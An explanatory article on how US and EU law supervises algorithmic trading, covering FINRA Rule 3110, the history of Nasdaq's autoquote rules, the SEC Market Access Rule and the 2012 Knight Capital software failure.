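# Automated trading and the legal duty to supervise it

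## Orders, brokers and the duty to supervise

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides some or all of an order's terms (whether to trade, when, at what price, how much) with little or no human involvement. The trading is fully automated when no person approves the individual orders before they reach the market. Programs now do most of the trading on large exchanges. In a consultation paper, Australia's securities regulator, ASIC (2025), estimates that algorithmic trading makes up about 85% of trading in the country's listed shares, 94% in futures on the SPI 200 share index and 46% in three-year Treasury bond futures. It calls trading on Australian exchanges "now predominantly automated". The percentages do not show how many of the orders a person approved first, though the number is probably small given the speeds involved.

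Neither US nor EU securities law contains a general requirement that a person approve each order, so a program may lawfully send orders without human approval. The duties fall on the firm that runs the program or carries its orders. In the United States, that firm is usually a broker-dealer, a company registered to trade securities for customers or for itself. It has a legal duty of supervision, which means it must run a system reasonably designed to make its people and activities comply with the rules.

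The European position is similar. MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities markets, defines algorithmic trading partly by its limited or absent human intervention and sets conditions for firms that engage in it, which implies that EU law allows orders no person has approved. Adding a person does not take a firm outside those conditions. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a non-binding briefing for national supervisors. According to Manta and Marinai's summary, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, ESMA reads the directive to mean that trading stays algorithmic even where humans intervene, so long as an algorithm sets any one parameter of the order for a purpose other than routing or post-trade processing.

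### The path of an order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 200,000 shares of a company in one day. Showing the market the whole order would push the price up, so a trader at the fund gives it to a broker-dealer's program with instructions to buy steadily until the close and pay no more than $40.50 a share. The program splits the order into pieces of, say, 300 shares. It uses current market data to choose a time and price for each piece, then generates an electronic message such as "buy 300 shares at $40.02 or better."

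The message goes first to the broker-dealer's order management system, which records it. The firm's pre-trade controls then check the order automatically and block it if it breaks a set limit. They might compare the order's size with a maximum, its price with the last trade, and the customer's total purchases with a credit ceiling. If the order passes, a router sends it to one of the exchanges that trade the stock. An exchange is a regulated marketplace whose computers hold buy and sell orders and match them, usually by best price and then by time of arrival.

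The seller may be a market maker, a firm that continuously posts prices at which it will buy and sell. Its program has offered 500 shares at $40.02, and the exchange matches 300 of them with the fund's order. The exchange reports the trade to the firms on both sides, and the shares and money change hands on the next business day.

People could be involved at several points on this path. The fund's trader has already chosen the program and its price ceiling. The broker-dealer could hold each 300-share message in a queue until an employee clicks to release it, or it could let the messages go while a trading desk watches them on a screen. The desk would have a kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending more. Risk staff set the limits in the pre-trade controls, perhaps weeks earlier. After the close, compliance staff can review the records. Exchange staff can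 halt trading in a stock or cancel plainly mistaken trades.

Whether a person can approve every order depends on the business. If the fund cuts 200,000 shares into lots of 300, it sends 667 orders, or one every 35 seconds of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. A clerk could approve those, though the fund would miss some prices. If the market maker quotes 2,000 stocks and revises each quote once a second, it sends 2,000 messages in about the time the clerk needs to read one. Quotes that waited for approval would also be out of date when they arrived, and faster traders would profit from them at the market maker's expense. A rule requiring human approval of every order would therefore inconvenience the fund but put the market maker out of business, at least in its present form.

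### Four meanings of supervision

In ordinary speech, any of these arrangements might count as supervising the program, though they differ in what people do and when they do it.

| What people do | Trading example |
|---|---|
| Approve each act (human approval, or "human in the loop") | The program proposes to buy 300 shares and sends nothing until a trader clicks. |
| Monitor, with power to stop (human monitoring, or "human on the loop") | The program trades alone while a trader watches its position and can press the kill switch. |
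| Set limits in advance | A risk manager caps orders at 5,000 shares, and the system blocks one for 50,000 with nobody looking. |
| Answer afterwards | A compliance officer finds an odd pattern in yesterday's trades, and the firm must investigate and account for it. |

Each arrangement can fail in a different way. Someone who has approved 600 orders since the morning may approve the bad one too. A trader watching a screen needs at least a few seconds to notice and understand a problem, and a fast program can send thousands of orders in that time. Automatic limits act as fast as the program, but they stop only the errors that somebody foresaw. A 5,000-share cap lets through an order for 4,900 shares, even if the program repeats it a thousand times. Making people answer for errors afterwards helps only by changing what they do beforehand.

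Firms therefore combine them, and regulators tend to recommend a mix too. AI agents are systems built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks without step-by-step instructions. For these agents, FINRA's oversight report for 2027 suggests narrow access to systems (with no access to trading), activity logs and clear authority to shut the agents down, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

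### Failure to supervise under the Exchange Act

"Supervision" has a specific legal meaning in the US that starts with Section 15 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The section, whose text appears in GovInfo's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, bars brokers and dealers, with narrow exceptions, from trading securities unless they register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US government's securities regulator. A registered firm must also join a securities association or trade only on an exchange it belongs to. In practice, the association is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes and enforces rules for broker-dealers under the SEC's oversight. The pension fund in the example need not register, but its order can reach the exchange only through a registered firm, and that firm is the one regulators hold to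 account.

Section 15(b)(4)(E) allows the SEC to discipline a firm that has "failed reasonably to supervise". The SEC must establish that someone subject to the firm's supervision violated the securities laws or the rules under them, and that the firm did not reasonably supervise that person with a view to preventing such violations. It can then censure the firm, limit its business, suspend it for up to twelve months or revoke its registration. Paragraph (b)(6) extends this ground for discipline to individuals, so the SEC can also suspend a manager or bar them from the industry.

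Congress wrote a defence with two conditions into the same paragraph. First, there must have been procedures, and a system for applying them, that "would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect, insofar as practicable," the violation. Second, the supervisor must have carried out his or her own duties under those procedures, without reasonable cause to believe that people were disregarding them. A manager who knows that the trading desk ignores the procedures therefore cannot use the defence, however good the procedures are.

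The wording fits software awkwardly because the violation has to come from "another person", which under the Exchange Act means a human being or an organisation, not a program. If a programmer writes a strategy that misleads other traders with orders it will cancel, a manager who overlooked the signs may have failed to supervise the programmer. But if a program floods the market because of a bug and no individual has broken any rule, paragraph (b)(4)(E) does not apply, however bad the damage, because no supervised person committed a violation. For such cases regulators need rules that bind the firm directly, such as the SEC's Market Access Rule, which requires automatic checks on orders, or FINRA's rule on supervision.

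### FINRA Rule 3110

FINRA's rules carry more weight than a trade club's by-laws. FINRA must file every proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and, if its approval is needed, generally has up to 240 days to approve or reject it, according to FINRA's October 2026 regulatory agenda.

FINRA's rule *3110. Supervision* requires each firm to maintain a system to supervise its people that is "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's rules. *Regulatory Notice 14-10* traces this standard to a rule of FINRA's predecessor, the NASD. The firm must have written procedures, put a registered principal (someone registered with FINRA as a supervisor) in charge of each type of business, and assign every registered employee to a supervisor. Supervisors may not supervise their own activities, so the trader who runs a program should not review its trades.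 A firm too small to separate the two roles can document why and make other arrangements. Every firm must review its businesses at least once a year, and it keeps final responsibility for supervision even if it delegates the work.

Rule 3110 differs from the statute in two ways that matter for automated trading. First, it requires a firm to have a supervisory system, and nothing in the text makes a breach depend on an employee first violating another rule. A firm with no sensible procedures for its trading programs is therefore in breach before anything goes wrong. Second, although the opening paragraph concerns the activities of people, paragraph (b) extends the written procedures to the "types of business" in which the firm engages. Trading by program is a type of business, regardless of who or what picks the orders. FINRA reads its rule this way, and its guidance page for firms, *Algorithmic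 Trading*, lists Rule 3110 among the rules that govern firms with algorithmic strategies.

"Reasonably designed" is a standard for the supervisory system, and a bad outcome does not by itself prove that the system fell below it. FINRA acknowledges on the same guidance page that a "reasonable supervision and control program may not prevent every possible failure". What counts as reasonable also varies by firm. Under the notes to Rule 3110, firms are to consider their size and structure, the complexity of their products, the volume of business, the disciplinary history of their staff and any "red flags", meaning signs of irregularity or misconduct. A small broker that passes a few customer orders a day through another company's program can meet the standard with much less supervision than a firm that runs its own strategies in thousands of stocks, but both must do more once warning signs appear.

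Because the rule is flexible, a firm cannot tell from it how much testing or monitoring is enough, and may find out only when an examiner or a judge reviews its choices. FINRA's guidance is slightly more specific. It recommends that firms assess the risks of their algorithmic strategies as a whole, control how staff develop and install code, and test strategies before using them. It also recommends reviewing trading after a strategy starts or changes and keeping compliance staff in contact with the people who build the strategies, but it does not list approval of individual orders.

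Under the reasonableness test, a manager can be cleared of failing to supervise even when the firm broke the rules, as a case from outside algorithmic trading shows. In 2014 the SEC charged Charles Yancey, chief executive of the broker-dealer Penson, with failing reasonably to supervise two employees who had allegedly aided the firm's violations of Regulation SHO, which governs short selling. The SEC's initial decision in 2015 found that Yancey had not failed in that duty.

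### What a principal must review, and when

Rule 3110(b)(2) requires procedures for a registered principal to review "all transactions" in the firm's securities business, with written evidence of the review. This can look like a requirement of human approval, but most automated trading would be impossible if a person had to study every trade.

The review can take place after the trade, because a transaction is a completed trade, whereas an order is only a request for one. A supplementary note also qualifies the requirement to review "all" transactions. FINRA allows a firm to conduct a risk-based review, without examining each transaction in detail, if its review system gives it enough information to focus on the areas with the greatest numbers and risks of violation. Software therefore does much of the work of supervising trading programs. In the example, it could compare the fund's 667 purchases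 with the day's prices and pass the three most unusual to a principal, who would examine them and sign a record.

Paragraph (d) is narrower, and it also concerns trades that have already happened. Firms must have a process for spotting trades that may involve insider trading or manipulation in the firm's own accounts, its employees' accounts and those of certain relatives, and must promptly investigate any they find.

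Rule 3110 mentions "review and endorsement of customer orders" under paragraph (b)(2) only to define which offices need closer oversight. "Endorsement" might suggest a signature before the order goes out, but the phrase sets no time for the endorsement and can hardly override a note that excuses firms from examining each transaction in detail.

Rule 3110 has no language requiring prior approval of orders, though FINRA evidently requests such approval when it wants it. Under Rule 2210, a principal must approve many communications with retail customers before the firm uses them. In July 2026 FINRA proposed to replace some of that prior approval with risk-based review, a change that Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210* (2026) counts among the most significant in the area in over a decade. FINRA was still reviewing comments in October and expected to file the proposal with the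 SEC in the second quarter of 2027. It also recommends prior approval for some sales. Almazora reports that the 2027 oversight report highlights sign-off by a principal on every customer subscription as a practice for firms that sell private credit funds. Such subscriptions come slowly enough for a person to read them.

A change does not seem close either. None of the 21 current priorities on FINRA's October 2026 agenda is a proposal to make a person approve orders. Those on supervision deal with branch offices, supervisors who work from home and remote inspections. A separate item covers draft guidance on how FINRA's rules apply to the use of AI tools.

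## Nasdaq's manual-entry rules and their removal

In the 1990s and early 2000s, FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, required market makers on Nasdaq, the stock market it then owned, to type in certain changes to their quotes rather than automate them. That rule is documented, while an often retold story from 1987 about a Nasdaq keyboard concerns orders rather than quotes and depends on one man's memory.

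### Peterffy's typing machine

Nasdaq went live in February 1971 as a system for displaying prices. According to the SEC Historical Society, it linked about 1,000 market makers and reported trading volume only after the close. By 1987 traders could also type orders into a Nasdaq terminal. Thomas Peterffy, later chairman of the brokerage firm Interactive Brokers, had a terminal but did not want to enter orders by hand. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012), he and his engineers hacked into the terminal and wired it to their own computer, which traded automatically.

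In an interview carried by Public Radio Tulsa (2015), Peterffy says that a Nasdaq official came to look at the installation and asked how it worked. After Peterffy explained, the official said he didn't think this was allowed and went back to his office to check. He phoned to say that the rulebook forbade cutting wires, that all orders had to be entered through the keyboard, and that Peterffy had one week to fix the problem. The engineers built a machine with rubber fingers that pressed the keys. It satisfied the rules, according to New Hampshire Public Radio, and on busy days it typed so fast that it sounded like a machine gun.

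If this is what happened, the official's intervention changed the trading very little. The computer chose the trades both before and after his visit, and nobody read the orders before they went out. The rule, as he explained it, specified how orders had to enter the market, and the machine entered them that way. He may not have cared whether a person was behind each order. His remark about the wires suggests that he was at least as worried about Nasdaq's equipment as about who was trading.

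The evidence for the story is thin. Peterffy told it about 25 years after the event, and he had an interest in telling it well. BloombergQuint's *Billionaire Who Once Built Robots to Trade Goes to War With Them* repeats it, but quotes the radio report for the machine-gun detail, so it is not independent confirmation. The keyboard rule itself appears only in Peterffy's and his interviewer's accounts of the official's telephone call. In 1986 Nasdaq's operating rules were in Schedule D of the NASD's by-laws, and the NASD was proposing to move material there from its symbol directory and other publications. A keyboard rule could have been in any of these, or the official could have read some general provision about terminals strictly. The main event is plausible enough, but the story is weak evidence of what Nasdaq's rules required in 1987.

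### The Autoquote Policy

The rule that survives in print is the NASD's Autoquote Policy, numbered IM-4613. With some exceptions, it prohibited market makers in Nasdaq stocks from using software to automatically update their quotes, which are their bids (prices to buy) and offers (prices to sell). Its text does not refer to Peterffy or to orders typed by customers.

The policy's starting date is uncertain. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (1996), the NASD treats the policy as an existing one and asks to extend it, to remove any doubt about whether it had lapsed once Nasdaq finished installing its new Nasdaq Workstation II terminals. The ban was presumably about the equipment, since an upgrade might have ended it. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (1995), Nasdaq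 was installing the terminals region by region, and some subscribers would keep the old ones in the meantime. The NASD therefore probably adopted the policy, or last renewed it, before the installation was complete, which puts it in 1996 at the latest.

The NASD justified the ban by citing the "negative impact on the capacity and operation of Nasdaq" of programs that kept a firm's quote away from the best price. Market makers had reason to run such programs because they had to post a bid and an offer continuously in every stock in which they were registered, even when they would rather not trade. A reluctant firm could offer stock slightly above the lowest offer in the market, so that buyers went elsewhere. But when other firms raised their offers, its own could become the lowest and attract buyers. A program could prevent that by moving the firm's quote whenever the best price changed.

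Suppose twenty firms make a market in a stock and fifteen run programs of this kind. One change in the best offer could then produce fifteen more messages, none of which would give a buyer a better price. The programs could also trigger one another. If the firm with the lowest offer raised it, another firm's offer would become the lowest, and that firm's program would raise it too, leaving a third firm with the lowest offer. Nasdaq's computers had to process all of these messages.

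The older version of the policy had two exceptions. A program could update a quote in response to the firm's own trade in the stock. It could also send an update that required "a physical entry", for example when a trader typed a price into the firm's internal system and the system forwarded it to Nasdaq. In 1996 the NASD proposed an express exception for customers' limit orders, orders to trade at a stated price or better, because a new SEC rule required market makers to display many of them. It proposed another for electronic communications networks, private systems that displayed and matched orders. Nasdaq's software could not yet show a price to buy without a price to sell, so these networks needed to generate the missing side automatically. All four exceptions appear in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (1999).

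Software could therefore change a quote without human involvement in response to a trade or a customer's order. Nasdaq's own Small Order Execution System, which automatically matched small customer orders with market makers' quotes, did so too. If a firm reached its limit for such trades, the system could post a new quote for it at a preset distance from the old one. In the 1996 notice published by the SEC, the NASD acknowledged that this feature had contributed to "locked or crossed markets" (where one firm's bid equalled or exceeded another's offer) in turbulent conditions. Its remedy was to reprogram the feature to move only the side of the quote that had run out. It did not propose that a person approve the new quote, which would have been an obvious step if the keyboard requirement had been about human responsibility.

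A separate provision, Rule 4613(b), also reproduced in the SEC's 1999 notice, required a market maker to trade at its displayed price with any NASD member that sent it an order, for at least a normal unit of trading. The duty was the same whether a trader typed the quote by hand or a program set it, so a firm could not avoid honoring a bad quote by blaming its software.

### The offer at 20 1/4

The NASD first relaxed the ban for stocks listed on an exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange, that its members also traded off the exchange. The SEC approved the amendment in November 1997, and the part on computer-generated quotes took effect on December 22. The NASD explained the change to its members in *SEC Approves Changes To Third Market Trading Rules* (1998).

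The SEC had created much of the need for the change. In 1996 it extended to exchange-listed stocks generally a rule that required off-exchange dealers to publish continuous quotes in any stock where they had more than 1% of the trading. Because dealers now had to quote more, the SEC thought a ban on computer-generated quotes was no longer appropriate. It reasoned that the ban could obstruct trading strategies that depended on automation and disadvantage firms that would otherwise use technology to meet their quoting duties. It urged the NASD and others to write standards that allowed computer-generated quotes as long as they contributed "value to the market".

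The relaxed rules covered only part of the exchange-listed market. Broadly, a stock qualified if it had traded on an exchange without interruption since April 26, 1979, or earlier. The old restrictions remained for more recent listings because lifting them would have conflicted with the plan governing the Intermarket Trading System, a network that connected the exchanges. The NASD also kept IM-4613 unchanged for Nasdaq stocks. Whether a market maker needed someone at the keyboard could therefore depend on when a company had listed its shares, a distinction that makes sense as a compromise between trading systems but is unrelated to human judgment.

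The NASD wrote the ban and its exceptions for the exchange-listed stocks into Rule 6330(d). The rule prohibited programs from tracking the best price and moving a quote away from it "without any cognizable human intervention", a practice the Federal Register (1997) called "autoquoting away". It permitted automatic updates in response to the firm's own trades, updates that required a "physical, cognizable entry", and updates that reflected customers' limit orders. A program could also expose a customer's order to other traders in search of a better price, match or improve the best price in the national market, or add to the number of shares available there.

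The NASD illustrated the difference with an offer at 20 1/4, or $20.25 a share. Suppose a market maker is offering stock at 20 1/2 and the best offer elsewhere is 20 1/4. The market maker's program is allowed to lower its offer to 20 1/4, because this gives buyers another seller at the best price. If the market that had been offering at 20 1/4 then raises its price to 20 3/8, or $20.375, the program is not allowed to follow. The market maker may then be the only one offering at 20 1/4, and it must sell at that price to a buyer who asks. If it sells 1,000 shares, it receives $125 less than it would have at 20 3/8.

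A trader at the firm could avoid that by typing 20 3/8 into the firm's system, which would forward the new price to Nasdaq. This quote would be lawful because a person had typed it, even though it would be identical to the one the program was forbidden to send and buyers would lose the same eighth of a dollar.

Rule 6330(d) did not define "cognizable". In law the word usually means capable of being known or recognised, so the NASD presumably meant a human act that an examiner could identify. Peterffy's machine might have passed the test in IM-4613, which required only a physical entry, but it would have had more trouble with a rule that mentioned human intervention. A firm could manage without such a machine, however. Its program could display "20 3/8" on a screen, and a clerk who knew nothing about the stock could copy the number. That would be a recognisable physical entry by a human being,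 yet the clerk would contribute no more judgment than the machine did. The arrangement looks like human approval, but the rule did not require the person to have considered whether the price was right.

Requiring a keystroke for each quote slowed quoting, which was a simple way to limit messages in a market short of computing capacity. It may also have provided some protection against errors, since a person might notice an offer of 203 where 20 3/8 was meant, and a faulty program could not flood the market with messages. The NASD mentioned neither protection in its 1998 notice. It referred instead to the capacity of Nasdaq's systems and to whether traders could actually trade at the quotes they saw. The second concern was about the quality of quotes as well as the load on computers, because a price that moves away whenever the market approaches is of little use to investors. But having a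 person type the price did not make it easier to trade at.

### From permission to notice to nothing

In February 2000, the SEC further loosened the restrictions on exchange-listed stocks by exempting the NASD from parts of the Intermarket Trading System plan. Market makers could then, under certain conditions, generate quotes by computer in both older and newer listings.

By 2003 Nasdaq's IM-4613 still prohibited "autoquoting", which kept a quote away from the best price, but allowed "computer generated quoting" with Nasdaq's approval. The second term covered other updates made without a physical entry, apart from those already excepted. To get approval, a firm had to describe its system to Nasdaq in a letter and wait for a reply that set out the conditions. In a filing that the SEC (2003) published in August, Nasdaq replaced the letters with a standard form. An application counted as approved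 at the end of the fifth business day unless Nasdaq had rejected it by e-mail or fax. The firm also had to give five business days' notice before changing anything it had described.

Nasdaq wanted the new procedure because it would be simpler and quicker and would let firms plan around a known date. But the form also came closer to securing accountability than the keystroke had, because it gave Nasdaq a description of the firm's quoting system and a signed promise to comply with any conditions. Nasdaq could revoke its approval to preserve system capacity, enforce the law or protect investors. Under IM-4613, the test had been whether a human act lay behind an individual quote, but now Nasdaq staff could consider the whole program before it ran. They may not have considered it closely, since the firm could go ahead if they did nothing for five days.

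In November 2004 the SEC (2004) approved the removal of Rule 6330(d), so that market makers could generate quotes in exchange-listed stocks without its limits. Nasdaq had assured the SEC that the old capacity constraints were gone and that Nasdaq could now request more capacity for these quotes if it paid for it. The SEC expected automation to make quotes more accurate and to remove a competitive disadvantage for market makers. It also reported no known negative effects from computer-generated quoting under the exemption. Because the exemption had lasted for years, this is some evidence that the practice was safe, but the SEC cited no study, and firms had been quoting under conditions that the new rule removed. The SEC received no comment letters on the proposal.

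The remaining restrictions on Nasdaq stocks ended a few months later. In a filing that the SEC (2005) published in February, Nasdaq attributed the limits in IM-4613 to "capacity and operational constraints that no longer exist". Its systems could handle far more than current or foreseeable traffic, so it had "not found occasion to reject or condition approval" of any firm's application. It therefore proposed to abolish the application as needless paperwork.

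This record is less impressive than it appears. The statement comes directly after Nasdaq's description of the 2003 procedure and probably covers only the year and a half since then. According to the filing that the SEC published in 2003, Nasdaq's replies under the earlier system of letters did set conditions. Nasdaq also had a commercial interest in attracting more quotes. Still, if its staff never refused or restricted an application in that period, the procedure cannot have stopped many bad programs, unless firms that expected a refusal did not apply.

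Nasdaq gave another reason for dropping the forms that had more to do with supervision. It said it had learned more from "ongoing personal contact" with the firms' programmers and traders than from the applications. This is believable, since a programmer can answer questions that a form does not anticipate. But firms had been required to file the forms, and the proposal did not require them to talk to Nasdaq.

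The 2005 change also ended the ban on autoquoting away. Nasdaq argued that quotes behind the best price had become useful because large incoming orders regularly "sweep the book", buying or selling at one price after another until they are filled. An offer at 20 3/8 might find a buyer even while another firm offered at 20 1/4. A separate rule still required a market maker's quotes to be reasonably related to the prevailing market.

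Nasdaq replaced the application with a power to impose temporary restrictions on automated quotes and orders when its systems needed protection. The power covered every participant in its market, whereas IM-4613 had mainly concerned market makers. Nasdaq meant the power for problems such as a fault at one firm or an unexpected surge in messages, and it intended to propose a permanent rule if a problem could not be resolved within a month. The SEC published the change as a "non-controversial" one that took effect on filing. Market makers remained subject to the NASD's general duty of supervision, but the filing did not require them to test their quoting programs or to have anyone watch the programs run.

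## Knight Capital and the Market Access Rule

When Nasdaq lifted its last standing limits on automated quotes in 2005, it did not require firms to check a trading program's output before it reached the market. The SEC imposed that requirement in November 2010 by adopting Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. The rule requires broker-dealers to test orders automatically against preset limits before sending them to an exchange, but it does not require a person to approve them. On August 1, 2012, about a year after firms first had to comply, the broker-dealer Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because faulty software bought and sold shares for 45 minutes. The SEC's case against Knight shows in some detail how the agency interpreted the rule.

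### Why the checks come before the order

By 2010 many brokers let hedge funds and other customers send orders electronically under the broker's identifier, the code that shows the exchange which member is responsible. Some of these orders went straight to the exchange, bypassing the broker's systems, and some passed through no filter at all, an arrangement known as "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know it was happening. Some brokers relied solely on the customer's assurance that it had suitable controls.

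*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that adopted the rule, supports automatic checks mostly with arithmetic. Algorithms could by then place more than 1,000 orders a second. If one malfunctioned and sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, a firm that took two minutes to detect the problem would have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A check that runs before each order leaves the firm can block the first one that breaks a limit. The SEC concluded that effective financial controls "must be automated and applied on a pre-trade basis".

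The SEC proposed the market access rule on January 26, 2010, more than three months before the "flash crash" of May 6, so the crash cannot have been the original reason for it. In the crash, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 1,000 points in a few minutes and quickly recovered much of the loss. Accounts of the rule often begin there, and Fortune (2016), for instance, correctly says that the SEC adopted the rule after the crash. In the adopting release, the SEC cites the crash as an example of how fast prices can move across many securities, not as a case of missing controls at a broker.

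Nearly all of the 47 letters that the SEC received supported the rule's aim. Commenters disagreed mainly about who should run the checks. Some reasonably wanted the exchanges to do it, because an exchange could treat every order alike. But an exchange can check only the orders it receives, and a customer can run up losses on several exchanges at once. The SEC let brokers use tools supplied by exchanges but kept the brokers responsible for the checks.

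### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

Paragraph (b) of the Market Access Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) imposes a general duty on broker-dealers with access to an exchange or an alternative trading system, which is a type of private trading venue. They must maintain controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed to manage" the risks of that access. The duty covers a firm's trading for itself and for customers. The wording resembles FINRA's Rule 3110, but the Market Access Rule also specifies particular controls, so a firm has less freedom to decide what is reasonable.

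The firm must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed them. The SEC wanted firms to count open orders as well as completed trades. Suppose a customer with a $1 million limit has bought $600,000 of stock and has open orders for another $300,000. The firm must reject a new order for $200,000, because the customer's total would reach $1.1 million if every order traded.

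One commenter proposed counting only completed trades and blocking further orders once the customer had passed the limit. The SEC refused, since a fast program can build up a large exposure before those trades are counted. But because some strategies cancel most of their orders, the SEC lets a broker discount open orders that will probably never trade, if it uses a reasonable model and keeps checking the model's accuracy. A broker may also divide a limit among exchanges. If it splits $1 million equally among five, each gets $200,000, and the customer cannot use spare room on one exchange to exceed the limit on another.

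To prevent erroneous orders, the firm's systems must reject orders that appear to be duplicates and orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, either individually or "over a short period of time". The SEC's example of a manual error is a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. The short-period requirement covers a program that keeps sending orders just under the size cap. The firm could stop such a program by, for example, limiting the number of shares it can send in any ten seconds.

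Duplicate orders are harder to identify, because a program that splits a pension fund's order into small lots sends hundreds of nearly identical orders, all of them intended. Commenters warned that a strict filter would reject these legitimate orders. The SEC replied that the filter only had to be reasonably designed, and that brokers should consider how each customer usually trades. That is fair to customers, but brokers must guess how much repetition to allow.

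**Regulatory checks.** The firm's systems must block any order that fails a legal requirement that has to be met before the order goes out, such as obeying a trading halt or marking a sale as short (a sale of shares that the seller does not own). They must also block orders in securities that the firm or the customer may not trade. The firm must restrict its trading systems to people and accounts it has approved in advance. Its surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately, but the SEC added that they may check for fraud or manipulation later, as long as they do so in a timely fashion.

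Paragraph (d) is aimed at brokers that left the controls to their customers. It requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control", which means that the broker must be able to monitor the controls in real time and only the broker may adjust them. The broker can buy the software from an outside company or use an exchange's, but it cannot get it from the customer whose orders the software will check. The only exception is that the broker can, by written contract, give a customer control over some regulatory checks if that customer is itself a registered broker-dealer and has better access to the ultimate client. The broker remains responsible for those checks, and it cannot hand over control of the financial limits.

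At least once a year, the firm must review whether its controls work. Its chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Several firms asked to let a risk officer, a compliance officer or an outside company sign instead, but the SEC insisted on the chief executive because it wanted the most senior management to answer for the controls.

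Under the rule, people choose and change the limits, receive the trade reports, carry out the review and sign the certificate, but they do not have to approve individual orders. A firm could still have a clerk read every order before release, but it would also need the automatic checks to comply.

### The eighth server

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. The fullest description of its failure is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. But the findings are detailed, and much of what they describe is embarrassing enough that Knight had good reason to correct any mistakes.

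Knight's router, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares bought or sold and stopped the child orders once they had filled the parent. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order had been filled.

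In the summer of 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, due to begin on August 1. It wrote new code for SMARS to replace the old Power Peg function and reused that function's flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. Setting the flag to "yes" had once activated Power Peg and would now activate the new code. Reusing the flag was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server.

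Knight installed the new code in stages over several days, starting on July 27. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers that ran SMARS. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required such a check. Nobody noticed that the eighth server lacked the new code and still had Power Peg.

The first signs came before the market opened on August 1. At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began sending automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The wording may also have given little cause for concern, since Knight had abandoned Power Peg nine years earlier. Even so, the faulty installation had caused the messages, and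 anyone who traced them to it would have had up to an hour and a half to correct it before trading began.

Seven servers handled the new retail orders properly. The flag activated Power Peg on the eighth. If a customer wanted to buy 200 shares, that server bought them but failed to register the purchase, so it kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer's order was complete, but that record never reached SMARS.

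At the opening, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades had happened. It gave no automatic warnings and did not show the limits, which users had to know. At busy times it also fell behind and produced inaccurate reports, as it did that morning.

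Knight left the problem mainly to its technology staff, who tried to find the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse, because orders with the flag set to "yes" continued to arrive and, without the new code, activated Power Peg on those servers too. The staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

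Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. In that time, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades) for over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Some accounts, including the law firm WilmerHale's client note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, give 4 million as the number of orders, but in the SEC's order it is the number of executions. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was short by about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

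Knight's trading also changed the prices other traders got, some for the worse and some for the better. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's executions made up over half of the trading volume.

### When a limit would have stopped the trading

Knight had assigned the 33 Account a $2 million limit, counting long and short positions together, but had not connected that limit to any system that could block an order. It also had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block orders.

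At the end of the 45 minutes, Knight's long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion, an average increase of about $2.5 million a second. Suppose that Knight had set a firm-wide limit on this total, and that its ordinary business that morning had left some room beneath it. The faulty orders would have used up that room as follows.

| Room under the limit | Time to use it up at the average pace | Time at a quarter of that pace | Loss, if proportional to the position |
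|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | 3 seconds | $0.14 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | 2.7 minutes | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | 27 minutes | $69 million |

The slower pace is included because only one server was faulty at first, so the positions probably grew more slowly in the early minutes, though the SEC's order does not give a minute-by-minute account. But the rule requires firms to count open orders as well as completed trades, and this would have triggered the block sooner. The loss estimates are even rougher, because getting out of a large position costs proportionally more than getting out of a small one.

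On these assumptions, even the loosest of these limits would have saved Knight most of the money it lost. But much depends on what the limit measures. Knight's purchases and short sales differed by only $350 million at the end, so a $500 million limit on the firm's net position might never have stopped the trading, even though Knight was at risk on each of the 154 stocks.

A tight limit can also stop legitimate orders. Knight handled orders for many customers, and a firm-wide block would have halted those along with the faulty ones. A firm of this size therefore has good reason to set a high limit, but a higher limit lets an error run longer. This is presumably why the rule calls for finer limits, by sector or by security, where appropriate.

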